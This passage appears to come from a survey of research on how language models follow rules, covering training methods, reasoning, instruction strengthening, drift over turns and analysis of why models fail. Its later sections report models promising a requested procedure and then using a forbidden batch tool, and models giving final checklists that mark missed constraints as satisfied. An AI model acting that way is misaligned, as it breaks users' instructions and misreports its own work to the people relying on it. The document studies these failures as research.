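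Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, trained models on longer lists of rules than those in earlier data sets, which they say had at most ten rules per request. They used programs and language models to identify rules that an existing response already met, such as its number of paragraphs or level of formality, and added those rules to the request, so at least one text could satisfy most of the list. Several models then wrote new responses to the extended request and voted for the best one.

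The researchers first trained small models to imitate 30,000 of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with the per-rule score as the reward. Their test has four levels with increasingly complex lists and, judging by the rounding of the scores, 200 prompts per level. The table gives all-rules scores. Its last column averages the four levels and replaces the paper's own average, which also counts partial scores.

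| Model | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the original examples | 19.5% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on RECAST's examples | 18.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own version | 15.5% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 20.0% | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 13.5% | 16.9% |

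The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one almost nine times its size, which again suggests that training helped. But the gain on the hardest level was small, with 13 flawless responses (6.5%) instead of 7 (3.5%), and the other 93.5% still broke at least one rule. There was no clear gain on the easiest level.

Most of the remaining failures involved rules that a program checks, such as lengths and counts. On the hardest level, 10% of the trained Llama model's responses met all of these rules, while 53% met all the rules about style and content, according to a judge model. Judge models tend to be more lenient than programs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that long lists of examples teach a model to keep track of more requirements without teaching it to count.

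Judge models can also supply the reward. *VerIF* (2025) combined program checks with a judge and trained a model on five kinds of rule: length, keywords, format, content and style. The model also improved on most of the other rule types in IFEval. Trained with both kinds of check, it followed every rule in 84.5% of IFEval prompts. Training with the judge alone gave 76.2%, and training with programs alone gave 74.7%, even though programs can score every rule in IFEval. Replacing the judge, QwQ-32B, which reasons before its verdict, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B lowered the score to 76.9%.

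At Meta, He and colleagues applied this approach to a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. One model, trained on checklists written by human experts, writes a checklist for each training prompt. A second model, trained on human verdicts, decides whether a response meets each item. Extra criteria penalize responses that exploit the judge instead of doing the task. The training raised Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 percentage points and also improved its scores on MultiChallenge and IFEval.

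Those 6.7 points are a change in the all-rules score, which a small improvement on each rule can raise substantially. AdvancedIF's checklists average about 7.6 items. If failures were independent, a model that started at 50% would need to improve by only 1.5 points per item to gain as much. The result is therefore compatible with a slight improvement on every item, or with many responses that had narrowly failed and now pass. The same team created both the test and the training method, so an independent test would give more convincing evidence of how well the skill generalizes.

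### Whose rule comes first

None of this teaches a model whose rule to follow when two people disagree. Pyatkin and colleagues kept contradictory rules out of their training prompts, so the reward never depended on who wrote each rule. Training a model to prioritize rules requires examples in which they conflict. For example, an airline's system prompt forbids promising a refund, the customer demands one, and only a response that declines earns the reward. The training also needs to include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse customers in general.

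*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers, proposed training models to put privileged instructions first. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that the same idea applies within a single request, between the task and the rules attached to it. Their experiment shows how a reward can set such an order by accident. The program rewarded meeting the word count but not answering the flower shop's question, so the word count took priority.

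Models in OctoBench differed in whether they prioritized the system prompt or the user, which suggests that developers have not agreed on an order or have not trained it reliably. Developers choose this order in training, and there is no obvious reason for a larger model to learn the right one without being trained to.

### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model reason before it answers does not change its size or training. He et al. ran four models on AdvancedIF twice, once with their usual reasoning and once with as little as the settings allowed. The table shows how many percentage points the usual reasoning added to the all-rules score.

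| Model | Single complex request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.3 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Reasoning helped most with a long list of rules in a single message, where a model can go through the list and count the words of a draft before answering. It barely helped three of the four models follow system prompts. The system-prompt tasks have the longest checklists, so reasoning should have helped most there if the difficulty were keeping track of many rules. Perhaps the models overlooked the developer's rules while reasoning, or gave too much weight to the user's latest message, but the scores are consistent with either explanation.

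The average accuracy gain from extended reasoning also shrank from 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may need less reasoning to follow rules, or its minimal setting may still allow plenty of reasoning.

Pyatkin and colleagues also found that models trained to reason generalized better to unfamiliar rules. A Llama 3.1 base model trained to write out its reasoning scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu 3, which has the same base. On IFEval, however, the reasoning model scored 88.2%, four points lower than Tülu 3. The two models also differed in their earlier training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

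Reasoning can also make results worse. Some of the models Vasileva tested used up their token limit on reasoning and gave no answer, and her instruction to plan first did not consistently improve results. Reasoning also puts thousands of tokens between the rule and the reply. In AdvancedIF, however, the largest loss from reasoning was one point, well within what chance could produce. The evidence suggests that reasoning helps strong models from 2025 with complicated single requests but helps very little with standing rules set by a developer.

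### Making an instruction count for more

A model may have the skill to follow a rule and still give the rule too little influence over its choice of words. A technique called classifier-free guidance makes it possible to test this. The software calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, with and without the instruction, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\pi_\alpha\propto\pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

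With α = 1 the instruction has its normal effect, and with α = 2 the effect doubles on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the model has only two words to choose from and the instruction normally raises the probability of the first from 20% to 50%, α = 2 raises it to 80%.

*DIAL* (2026) applied this to six models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters. On IFEval, doubling the strength raised Ministral-8B from 54.5% to 67.1% and Phi-4 from 64.1% to 72.5%. The method teaches a model nothing new, so these models must already have been able to follow many of the rules they were breaking. The smallest model, LFM2.5, started at 83.7% and fell slightly.

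Calculating everything twice cuts throughput to between 41% and 86% of normal in a fast serving system. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on that imitates the effect by adjusting the model's internal state at every token, which keeps 96% to 99% of normal speed. When the rule was also in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B with the add-on passed 46 IFEval prompts that it had failed without the add-on, but failed 24 that it had passed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 45 prompts and lost 47.

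This seems to shift borderline cases more than it makes the model reliable on every rule. At double strength, Phi-4 obeyed punctuation rules twice as often (42% instead of 21%) but answered in the required language only 61% of the time instead of 90%. Strengthening instructions can also make a model follow bad ones. Phi-4 refused to play an evil character when the prompt asked for it, but partly complied when the instruction came only through the add-on.

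The add-on did not improve compliance with some rules at any strength. Llama 3.1 8B followed none of the 45 IFBench rules that govern words throughout a response, with or without it. Reinforcement learning had raised Tülu 3, built on the same base model, from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word rules, though the two sets of rules overlap only partly. Reinforcement learning could teach a missing skill that strengthening the instruction could not, and neither method required a bigger model.

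### Drift over ten turns

*DIAL* also tested how long a model keeps following an instruction. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, had to answer ten requests in a row and work a theme, such as superhero stories, into its replies. Two judge models rated how clearly the theme came through, from 0 to 2. When only the first message mentioned the theme, the score fell from 1.44 on the first turn to 0.64 on the second and 0.20 on the tenth, about the same as with no instruction (0.16). When every message repeated the theme, the score on the tenth turn was 1.27.

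The paper attributes the decline to attention fading as the conversation gets longer. But the score fell by more than half after one reply, which is too sudden for fading attention to fully explain. The model may have taken the theme as part of the first request only, in which case repeating it clarified that it applied to later replies too.

The add-on has access to the instruction at every token, but the theme still faded, with its score falling to 0.69 by the tenth turn. The researchers then put one to four unrelated earlier turns in front of half of the training requests. This long-context training nearly eliminated the drift. An overall score that also covers fluency and relevance stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 on the tenth turn without the long-context training. Training took 12 hours of processor time instead of 4.

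Training on longer conversations helped against drift only when combined with constant access to the instruction. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same long-context training to a version that changes the model's weights and receives the instruction only in the first turn. That version lost the theme on the second turn and scored 0.12 overall on the tenth.

### Repeating rules and storing them separately

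Repeating the rules is the simplest way to provide that access. It raised the per-rule score by 22.3 points in MMMT-IF and also helped in Laban and colleagues' split-up tasks and, with the caveats given earlier, in Mittal's prompts. Reminders take up little context. Repeating 300 tokens of rules in each of 50 turns adds 15,000 tokens, or only 300 if the software deletes the previous copy each time. But somebody has to know which rules to repeat, which is easier for a developer with a system prompt than when a customer mentions a rule in passing.

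Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated that step in a system called REA, described in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*. A very small model checks each user message for a standing instruction, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words". If it detects one, the software places the message at the front of the context for every later reply. The software includes other exchanges in full, compresses them or leaves them out, depending on their relevance.

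On an instruction test with Mistral 7B, adherence rose from 5.76 to 8.18, apparently out of ten. Without the instruction store, the same system scored 1.95, far worse than keeping the whole conversation. Selecting old messages by relevance is harmful here because it tends to drop rules that apply to every topic. For example, the rule "begin every response with the letter o" has nothing in common with a question about a paint set.

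The experiment also provides a clue about self-imitation, the suspected cause of drift in SEQUOR. With the instruction store in place, the model scored 6.63 when the context included all its earlier replies and 7.89 when it included none, so its own replies apparently lowered its score even when the rule was still in the context. Removing the replies also shortens the context, which could also explain the higher score, but length alone had little effect in several of the experiments described earlier.

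Some of REA's gain may come from training, because Hong and colleagues also trained Mistral on 40,000 conversations. The small recognizer found only 89% of standing instructions, and 38% of the messages it stored were not standing instructions. Missing a rule lowered adherence far more than storing an unnecessary message. Adherence fell to about 2.0 when the researchers withheld the true instructions, but only to about 7.7 when they added an ordinary message to the store. The published method never removes anything from the store, so if a user replaced one rule with another, as in SEQUOR, both would remain at the front of the context.

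In conversations of 60 or more turns, REA cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds because the model had less text to process. In two-turn exchanges, it increased response time by about 12%. The tests cover only models with up to 7 billion parameters. Current frontier models lose track of fewer rules, so they have less to gain from REA.

A store of this kind makes a model more reliable when a rule has dropped out of the context or become less prominent, but it can't help with a rule that the model is unable to follow even when the rule is prominent in the context.

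### Checking before the reply goes out

The programs that supply rewards in training can also check replies in everyday use. The software tests each reply and returns any that break a rule, with a note on what is wrong. If a share *p* of replies passes at first, the checker catches a share *d* of the rest, and the model repairs a share *c* of those, the share of good replies after one round is

$$p+(1-p)\,d\,c$$

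In CCTU, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors after feedback, and OpenAI o3 corrected 19%. If a model passes 75% of the time and a checker catches every error, one round of feedback would raise the share of correct replies to 91% at Opus 4.6's rate and 80% at o3's. In both cases, the round adds an average of a quarter of a reply, plus the delay. The next round may achieve less, because the model has already failed to fix the remaining replies, and repeated attempts in Vasileva's study tended to fail together. A repair can also break another rule, for example when a cut to meet the word limit removes a required word, so the software has to check the full list again.

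Such a loop improves what the user receives without making the model any more reliable. It is most effective for counts and formats, which models often get wrong and a program can check with few errors. Checking tone or relevance requires a judge model, whose false alarms add up as the number of rules grows. SEQUOR's judge wrongly rejected almost 12% of compliant answers in its validation test. At that rate, if errors were independent, a judge checking three rules would reject about 31% of fully compliant replies, and each unnecessary revision could introduce a new error.

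## Inability or disregard: what the errors reveal

A program that returns faulty replies for revision works the same way whatever caused the fault, but the cause matters for predicting whether the next model will make the same mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished a system's intent from its ability in 2018 and explained the distinction in a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast. He calls a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Such a system can still fail, just as a hard-working assistant may lack the skill or knowledge for a job. More skill would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. A system can also have the skill and use it for something other than what people want.

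Nobody can directly observe whether a language model is trying to follow a rule. Trying need not involve a conscious wish. It can mean that the rule influences the output, so that even failures come close to compliance. In this sense, Claude 4.7 Opus seems to have tried and failed when it narrowly missed Vasileva's rule about mirrored word counts. Disregard is more plausible when a model uses a batch tool after the user has forbidden it, even though it can open the files one at a time.

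| Observation | If the model tries and fails | If the model could comply but doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| It states the rule when asked | Often correctly | Often correctly |
| It gets several attempts at one prompt | Mixed results near the limit of its skill, constant failure beyond it | Much the same breach each time, unless the competing aim is weak |
| The user repeats the rule | Little change if the skill is missing | More compliance if repetition gives the rule more weight |
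| Someone removes a shortcut or a competing request | Little change | More compliance |
| A more capable model takes the test | Fewer breaches | No improvement unless training also changes |

Misunderstanding complicates these predictions. Suppose a user sets a budget and later asks for one more component. If the model takes the request as permission to exceed the budget, it breaks a rule it was able to follow, but by Christiano's definition it may still be trying to do what the user wants. Evidence that a model could have followed a rule is therefore not enough to show that it disregarded the rule.

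### Reciting a rule and breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models break rules that they can still state correctly. Kruthof wrote 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size. Seven models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns. In some conversations the user only said "Continue," while in others the user pressed for changes with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component." The full experiment, including single-turn and other comparisons, has 2,116 runs.

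After each of the first five turns, the software copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the brief. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it could not act as a reminder. Six of the models restated almost everything correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% because a token limit cut off most of its answers, and it reached 100% with a higher limit.

The table shows the share of final proposals that broke or stretched at least one constraint under pressure, even though the model could restate the brief. Two judge models rated the same proposals. For the last column, Claude Opus 4.6 separately checked the constraints one by one.

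| Model | Non-compliant, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Non-compliant, judged by GPT-5.4 | Average share of constraints missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

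The high non-compliance rates exaggerate how badly the models did. In 91% of the proposals that Opus marked as non-compliant, it rated the constraints as stretched rather than clearly violated. Its overall ratings also disagree with its checks of individual constraints. No brief has more than eight hard constraints, so a proposal that misses any must miss at least 12.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.2% on average, which means at most half of its proposals can have missed one, but Opus's overall rating marked 75% as non-compliant. At least a third of those proposals must therefore have passed every individual check.

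Human ratings give firmer evidence that pressure does harm. Raters who did not know which model or condition had produced a proposal found a clear violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. Both judge models also rated adherence lower under pressure, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Six turns of "Continue." did much less harm than six turns of pressure, so the content of the messages mattered more than their number.

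Most of the failures appeared early in the conversation. Kruthof had Opus score every turn for two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was non-compliant in 42% of conversations at the first turn, before any pressure, and in 79% after the first demand for changes. The share then rose only to 87% by the fifth turn. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21%. The longest conversation filled about 6% of the model's context window, so the failures can't be due to the rule being lost or too far back in the context.

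Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested recall in the same way but without pressing the model to change its work. A user sets one rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks related questions without repeating it. GPT-5.4 judged 875 replies from seven models, each given after 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12 turns. A reply passed only if it followed the rule and answered the current question. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could state the rule when asked for it in a copy of the conversation.

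Zhu and Yuan describe this as a collapse in which models remember a rule but stop following it. But the average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so models followed the rule hardly more often at the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, and the other six models passed between 90% and 100% of the time. Some of the 70 cases may also be replies that followed the rule but answered the question incompletely, since that counted as a failure too.

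A follow-up with six models, excluding Gemini, extended the conversations to 50 turns. Failures rose from four in 72 replies at turn 12 to seven in 72 at turn 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the seven failures broke rules that contained a number, and in all five the model stated the rule correctly and then miscounted within its own reply.

### What correct recall rules out

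Correct recall rules out the simplest kind of forgetting, where the model no longer has access to the rule, as can happen after compaction. In Kruthof's conversations, the brief was still in the context, so the model could copy it. As he points out, asking the model to state the constraints tests whether it can find and reproduce them, not memory. The question also draws attention to the rule, which an ordinary request for the next revision doesn't do. A rule can therefore be easy to retrieve and still have too little influence while the model writes.

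Correct recall doesn't show that the model disregarded the rule either. A student who can recite a 500-word limit may still hand in 530 words because they miscounted, or because they thought the last paragraph was worth the extra length. Zhu and Yuan's miscounted replies look like the first case, and Kruthof's results also partly fit that explanation. Models missed 19.8% of limits on resources but only 2.5% of prohibitions. To stay within a budget, a model has to update a running total with every component it adds, while to follow a prohibition it only has to leave something out.

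The models' own final checks don't show whether they miss constraints through inability or disregard. Kruthof's instructions asked for a checklist of constraints in the last message. He examined 282 cases in which one of five commercial models had missed a constraint. The checklist included that constraint in 229 cases. The model marked it as satisfied in 223 of these and never reported a breach. It openly proposed changing the constraint in only two of the 282 cases. The model may have failed to notice its error, or it may produce a favorable checklist whatever it has written. In either case, users can't rely on the checklist to find missed constraints.

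Reminders helped in some cases. When Kruthof had models go over the brief again after the second and fourth turns, Qwen3-235B's share of non-compliant proposals fell from 55% to 36%, but Llama 3.3 70B's stayed above 90%. In Zhu and Yuan's test, restating the rule fully repaired 49 of the 79 failures, so the models were often able to comply. The remaining 30 could reflect missing skill, a strong competing habit or an error by the judge.

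### Promising a procedure and skipping it

Rules about how to do a job can separate skill from choice better than rules about the finished text, because the software records every action. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) used such records to compare what models said they would do with what they did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, either by opening them one at a time or by using a tool that processed them in a batch. Each model had ten sessions with each of four wordings of the request, and a program calculated the share of files the model opened individually. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025.

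With the plainest wording, which Shin gives as "check these files," no model opened any file individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the requested procedure in all ten of its sessions but used the batch tool every time. That wording doesn't on its own forbid batch reading, so the sessions are better evidence that models break promises than that they break rules. When the request explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models opened between 90% and 100% of the files individually, while Llama 3.3 70B opened 10% and GPT-4o opened none.

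GPT-4o was able to open files individually, because it opened 62% of them that way when the request came from "a senior auditor" and 48% when the request mentioned a deadline the next day. Across the six models, the average rate of individual reading was higher with the deadline (75%) than with the explicit ban (66%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply take the quickest route, since a deadline should make a shortcut more attractive.

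Another experiment removed the batch tool. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini then opened every file individually, after opening none that way before. They evidently could read files individually all along and had been choosing the batch tool instead. The experiment can't show that they gave the instruction more weight, because individual reading was now the only way to do the job. Llama still opened only 24% of the files, so it may have had trouble completing such a long series of steps.

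The position of the instruction also mattered. Over 192 sessions, models opened 26% of the files individually when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when it appeared in several places. The wording was the same each time, so a difference in understanding probably does not explain the gap. More plausibly, models treat text in a tool description as background information, or repetition gives the instruction more influence. Even with the repeated instruction, models used other methods for about a third of the files. According to Shin, the framing of the request explained about four times as much of the variation as the position of the instruction.

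In 30 sessions with the plain wording, the model followed the procedure every time after a single correction from the user. A strong preference for batch reading would probably have persisted. The correction also showed that the user cared about the procedure, so some of the original failures may have been misunderstandings.

Shin also trained two small models on examples of correct behavior. The training changed which tool the models used, and they chose the right one for 67% of the files, but they never completed the whole task. This pilot, which had only 24 sessions, illustrates how both problems can affect the same job.

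### Random and systematic errors

If a model breaks a rule on one attempt, it may follow the rule on the next or fail again in the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a measure of this difference, which splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing different answers on different attempts. The paper compares failures that are mostly bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents.

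For a rule that a response either follows or breaks, the calculation is short. Suppose a model follows the rule with probability *p* on each attempt at a given prompt. Counting a breach as 1 and a success as 0, its average error is 1 − *p*, and this splits into

$$1-p=(1-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Dividing the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), by the total error gives *p*. Over a set of prompts, the share of error that comes from variance is

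$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

This is also the probability that the model will succeed on a fresh attempt at a prompt it has just failed. For example, two models may each fail 20% of the time. A second attempt repairs 80% of the failures if the model has a 20% chance of failing on each prompt, but none if it always fails on the same fifth of the prompts.

By this measure, the failures on Shin's plain request were purely systematic. He repeated it in 45 sessions with three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and no model opened any file individually in any session. The failures in Vasileva's test were partly systematic, since repeated responses to the same prompt tended to fail together.

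Vasileva's finding that failures on different rules are nearly independent doesn't contradict this. It concerns whether a response that breaks one rule is more likely to break another, not whether the same failure would happen again. Vasileva ran the main test at temperature zero, where a model should give much the same response every time, and scored one response per prompt. A failure in that test could be fully repeatable and still be unrelated to failures on other rules.

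A systematic error can also come from inability. A model that can't count to 50 will fail every time, however strongly the rule steers its output. Disregard can also cause inconsistent errors, since a model with a weak tendency to ignore a rule will ignore it on only some attempts. The comparison with wrong goals and accidents therefore works better when the system is clearly able to do the task, as Claude Sonnet 4 is when it opens files.

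*The Hot Mess of AI* is named after a theory Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, that behavior becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. In tests of this theory that use pass-or-fail rules, the share of error that comes from variance can rise simply because a model succeeds more often. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 95% on every prompt, that share also rises from 50% to 95%. But the variance itself falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, so the model has become more consistent. The growing share would be good news in this case, because the model would fail less often and a second attempt would fix most failures.

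### Faults in the tests

Some reported failures are not failures to follow instructions. Kruthof's own checks showed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a 4,096-token limit in 221 of its 304 runs, and that truncated answers initially made Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall look faulty. They also showed that GPT-5.4 rated adherence about half a point lower than Opus did for the same proposals, which raised GPT-5.4's own non-compliance rate from 8% to 42%. Vasileva also found refusals, missing answer tags and checking errors among the failures in her test.

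Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also suggest that Zhu and Yuan's test may be faulty. The model was third best of seven in Kruthof's comparison under both judges, but by far the worst in Zhu and Yuan's, where it passed only 62% of the time. Its score there was already 64% at turn 3, so long conversations can't be the reason. Either it is unusually bad at following the kinds of rules Zhu and Yuan used, or something about its output led the judge to reject it. Zhu and Yuan also give two sets of average scores by rule type, and the two sets don't match. Role-play rules come fourth of five in one and second in the other, so the paper's ranking of rule types is unreliable.

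Judges that see only the final text also struggle to tell whether a model followed rules about procedure. Shin asked nine people to decide from the text alone whether a model had followed its instructions. The majority recognized none of the 15 sessions in which it had. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have identified about five, so the raters were probably too suspicious as well as uninformed. Judges can avoid this problem by using a record of the model's actions.

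However, faults in the tests can't explain most of the evidence. The effect of pressure appeared under both of Kruthof's judges, and human raters found a larger fall in adherence than the judge model did for the same proposals. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write longer answers reduced its rate of non-compliance from 75% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. A fault that affects every condition equally also can't explain why models do worse when the user asks for novelty than when the user says "Continue." Shin's program counted opened files, so the difference between 0% and 100% when the batch tool was removed didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

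### Unreliable execution

Vasileva argues that models fail with many rules because they carry out each rule somewhat unreliably and the errors add up. On this view, rearranging the rules won't help, and models will improve only if they follow individual rules more reliably. In her test, a rule's position in the prompt made almost no difference (the average correlation with success was 0.03 in size), which is evidence against the idea that models overlook rules near the end of a list.

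Unreliable execution also explains Zhu and Yuan's counting errors, which occurred even though the models had the number and the conversation contained no instruction to ignore it. It fits the large gains between some model generations. If it were the main cause of all failures, the most capable models should break the fewest rules, and the rules they still break should be the hardest to follow.

Comparisons of larger and smaller models don't consistently confirm this. In Kruthof's test, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Flash-Lite. In Zhu and Yuan's test, GPT-5.4-mini failed twice in 125 replies and GPT-5.4 seven times, while DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed and the larger V4 Pro failed five times. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that larger models do better.

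Execution errors are an especially poor explanation for failures on easy actions. Claude Sonnet 4 opened 50 files one at a time when it had no alternative, but it opened none individually when it had an alternative, even though it was just as able to. Lack of skill also doesn't explain the empty code blocks in Vasileva's test.

### What training rewards

Shin argues that models skip procedures because their training rewards something else. In training based on human preferences, a text that promises careful work looks good whether or not the work happens. Let *y* be the text and *b* the model's actions. If the reward depends only on *y*, then

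$$R(y,b_{\text{procedure}})=R(y,b_{\text{shortcut}})$$

Two models that write the same text get the same reward, even if only one follows the procedure. Shin concludes that a gap between promise and action is inevitable.

The equation shows only that such a reward neither encourages nor discourages the procedure. To predict that models will take shortcuts, Shin also has to assume that something else in training favors less effort. That is plausible, but his experiments never varied the reward, and the companies that trained the six models don't publish enough detail to check what reward they used.

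Shin's evidence comes from differences between tasks. Models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal data before analyzing a document, even though no batch tool offered a shortcut there. Each figure is based on 300 sessions. Shin points out that written reasons improve the visible answer, while masking data first adds work that a reader may never notice.

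The two tasks also differ in difficulty, since writing a reason next to a decision is simpler than completing three steps in a fixed order. The models also differed too much for a single reward-based explanation. In a task that required reading three sources individually and then comparing them, Claude Sonnet 4 always complied, GPT-4o complied 16% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Their developers may have rewarded different things, but if the explanation can assume different rewards for each model, it can fit almost any result.

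A related possibility is that training teaches models to satisfy the latest request even when that means breaking earlier ones. This would explain why Flash-Lite's adherence dropped as soon as the user asked for changes. Kruthof doubts this is the whole explanation, because models given identical requests behaved very differently. But training can make some models more deferential than others, so the variation isn't strong evidence against this explanation. Kruthof leaves open whether models defer to the latest message, weigh conflicting instructions badly or aim for an impressive proposal.

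Rewards are a less natural explanation for errors that don't help the model meet a competing request, such as miscounting bullet points when the user asked for three and the answer fits easily into three. A reward could still be indirectly responsible if developers never trained the model to count, but the immediate cause would then be a missing skill, as in the execution account. The gains from targeted training fit both accounts, because practice can teach a skill and also change which request the model prioritizes.

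A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks. One copy would be rewarded for its final text alone, and the other would also have to follow the procedure, as checked against the record of its actions. If only the second copy stopped using the forbidden tool, and both could open files individually when no other tool was available, the reward would explain why the first copy kept using it. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether greater capability reduces the difference.
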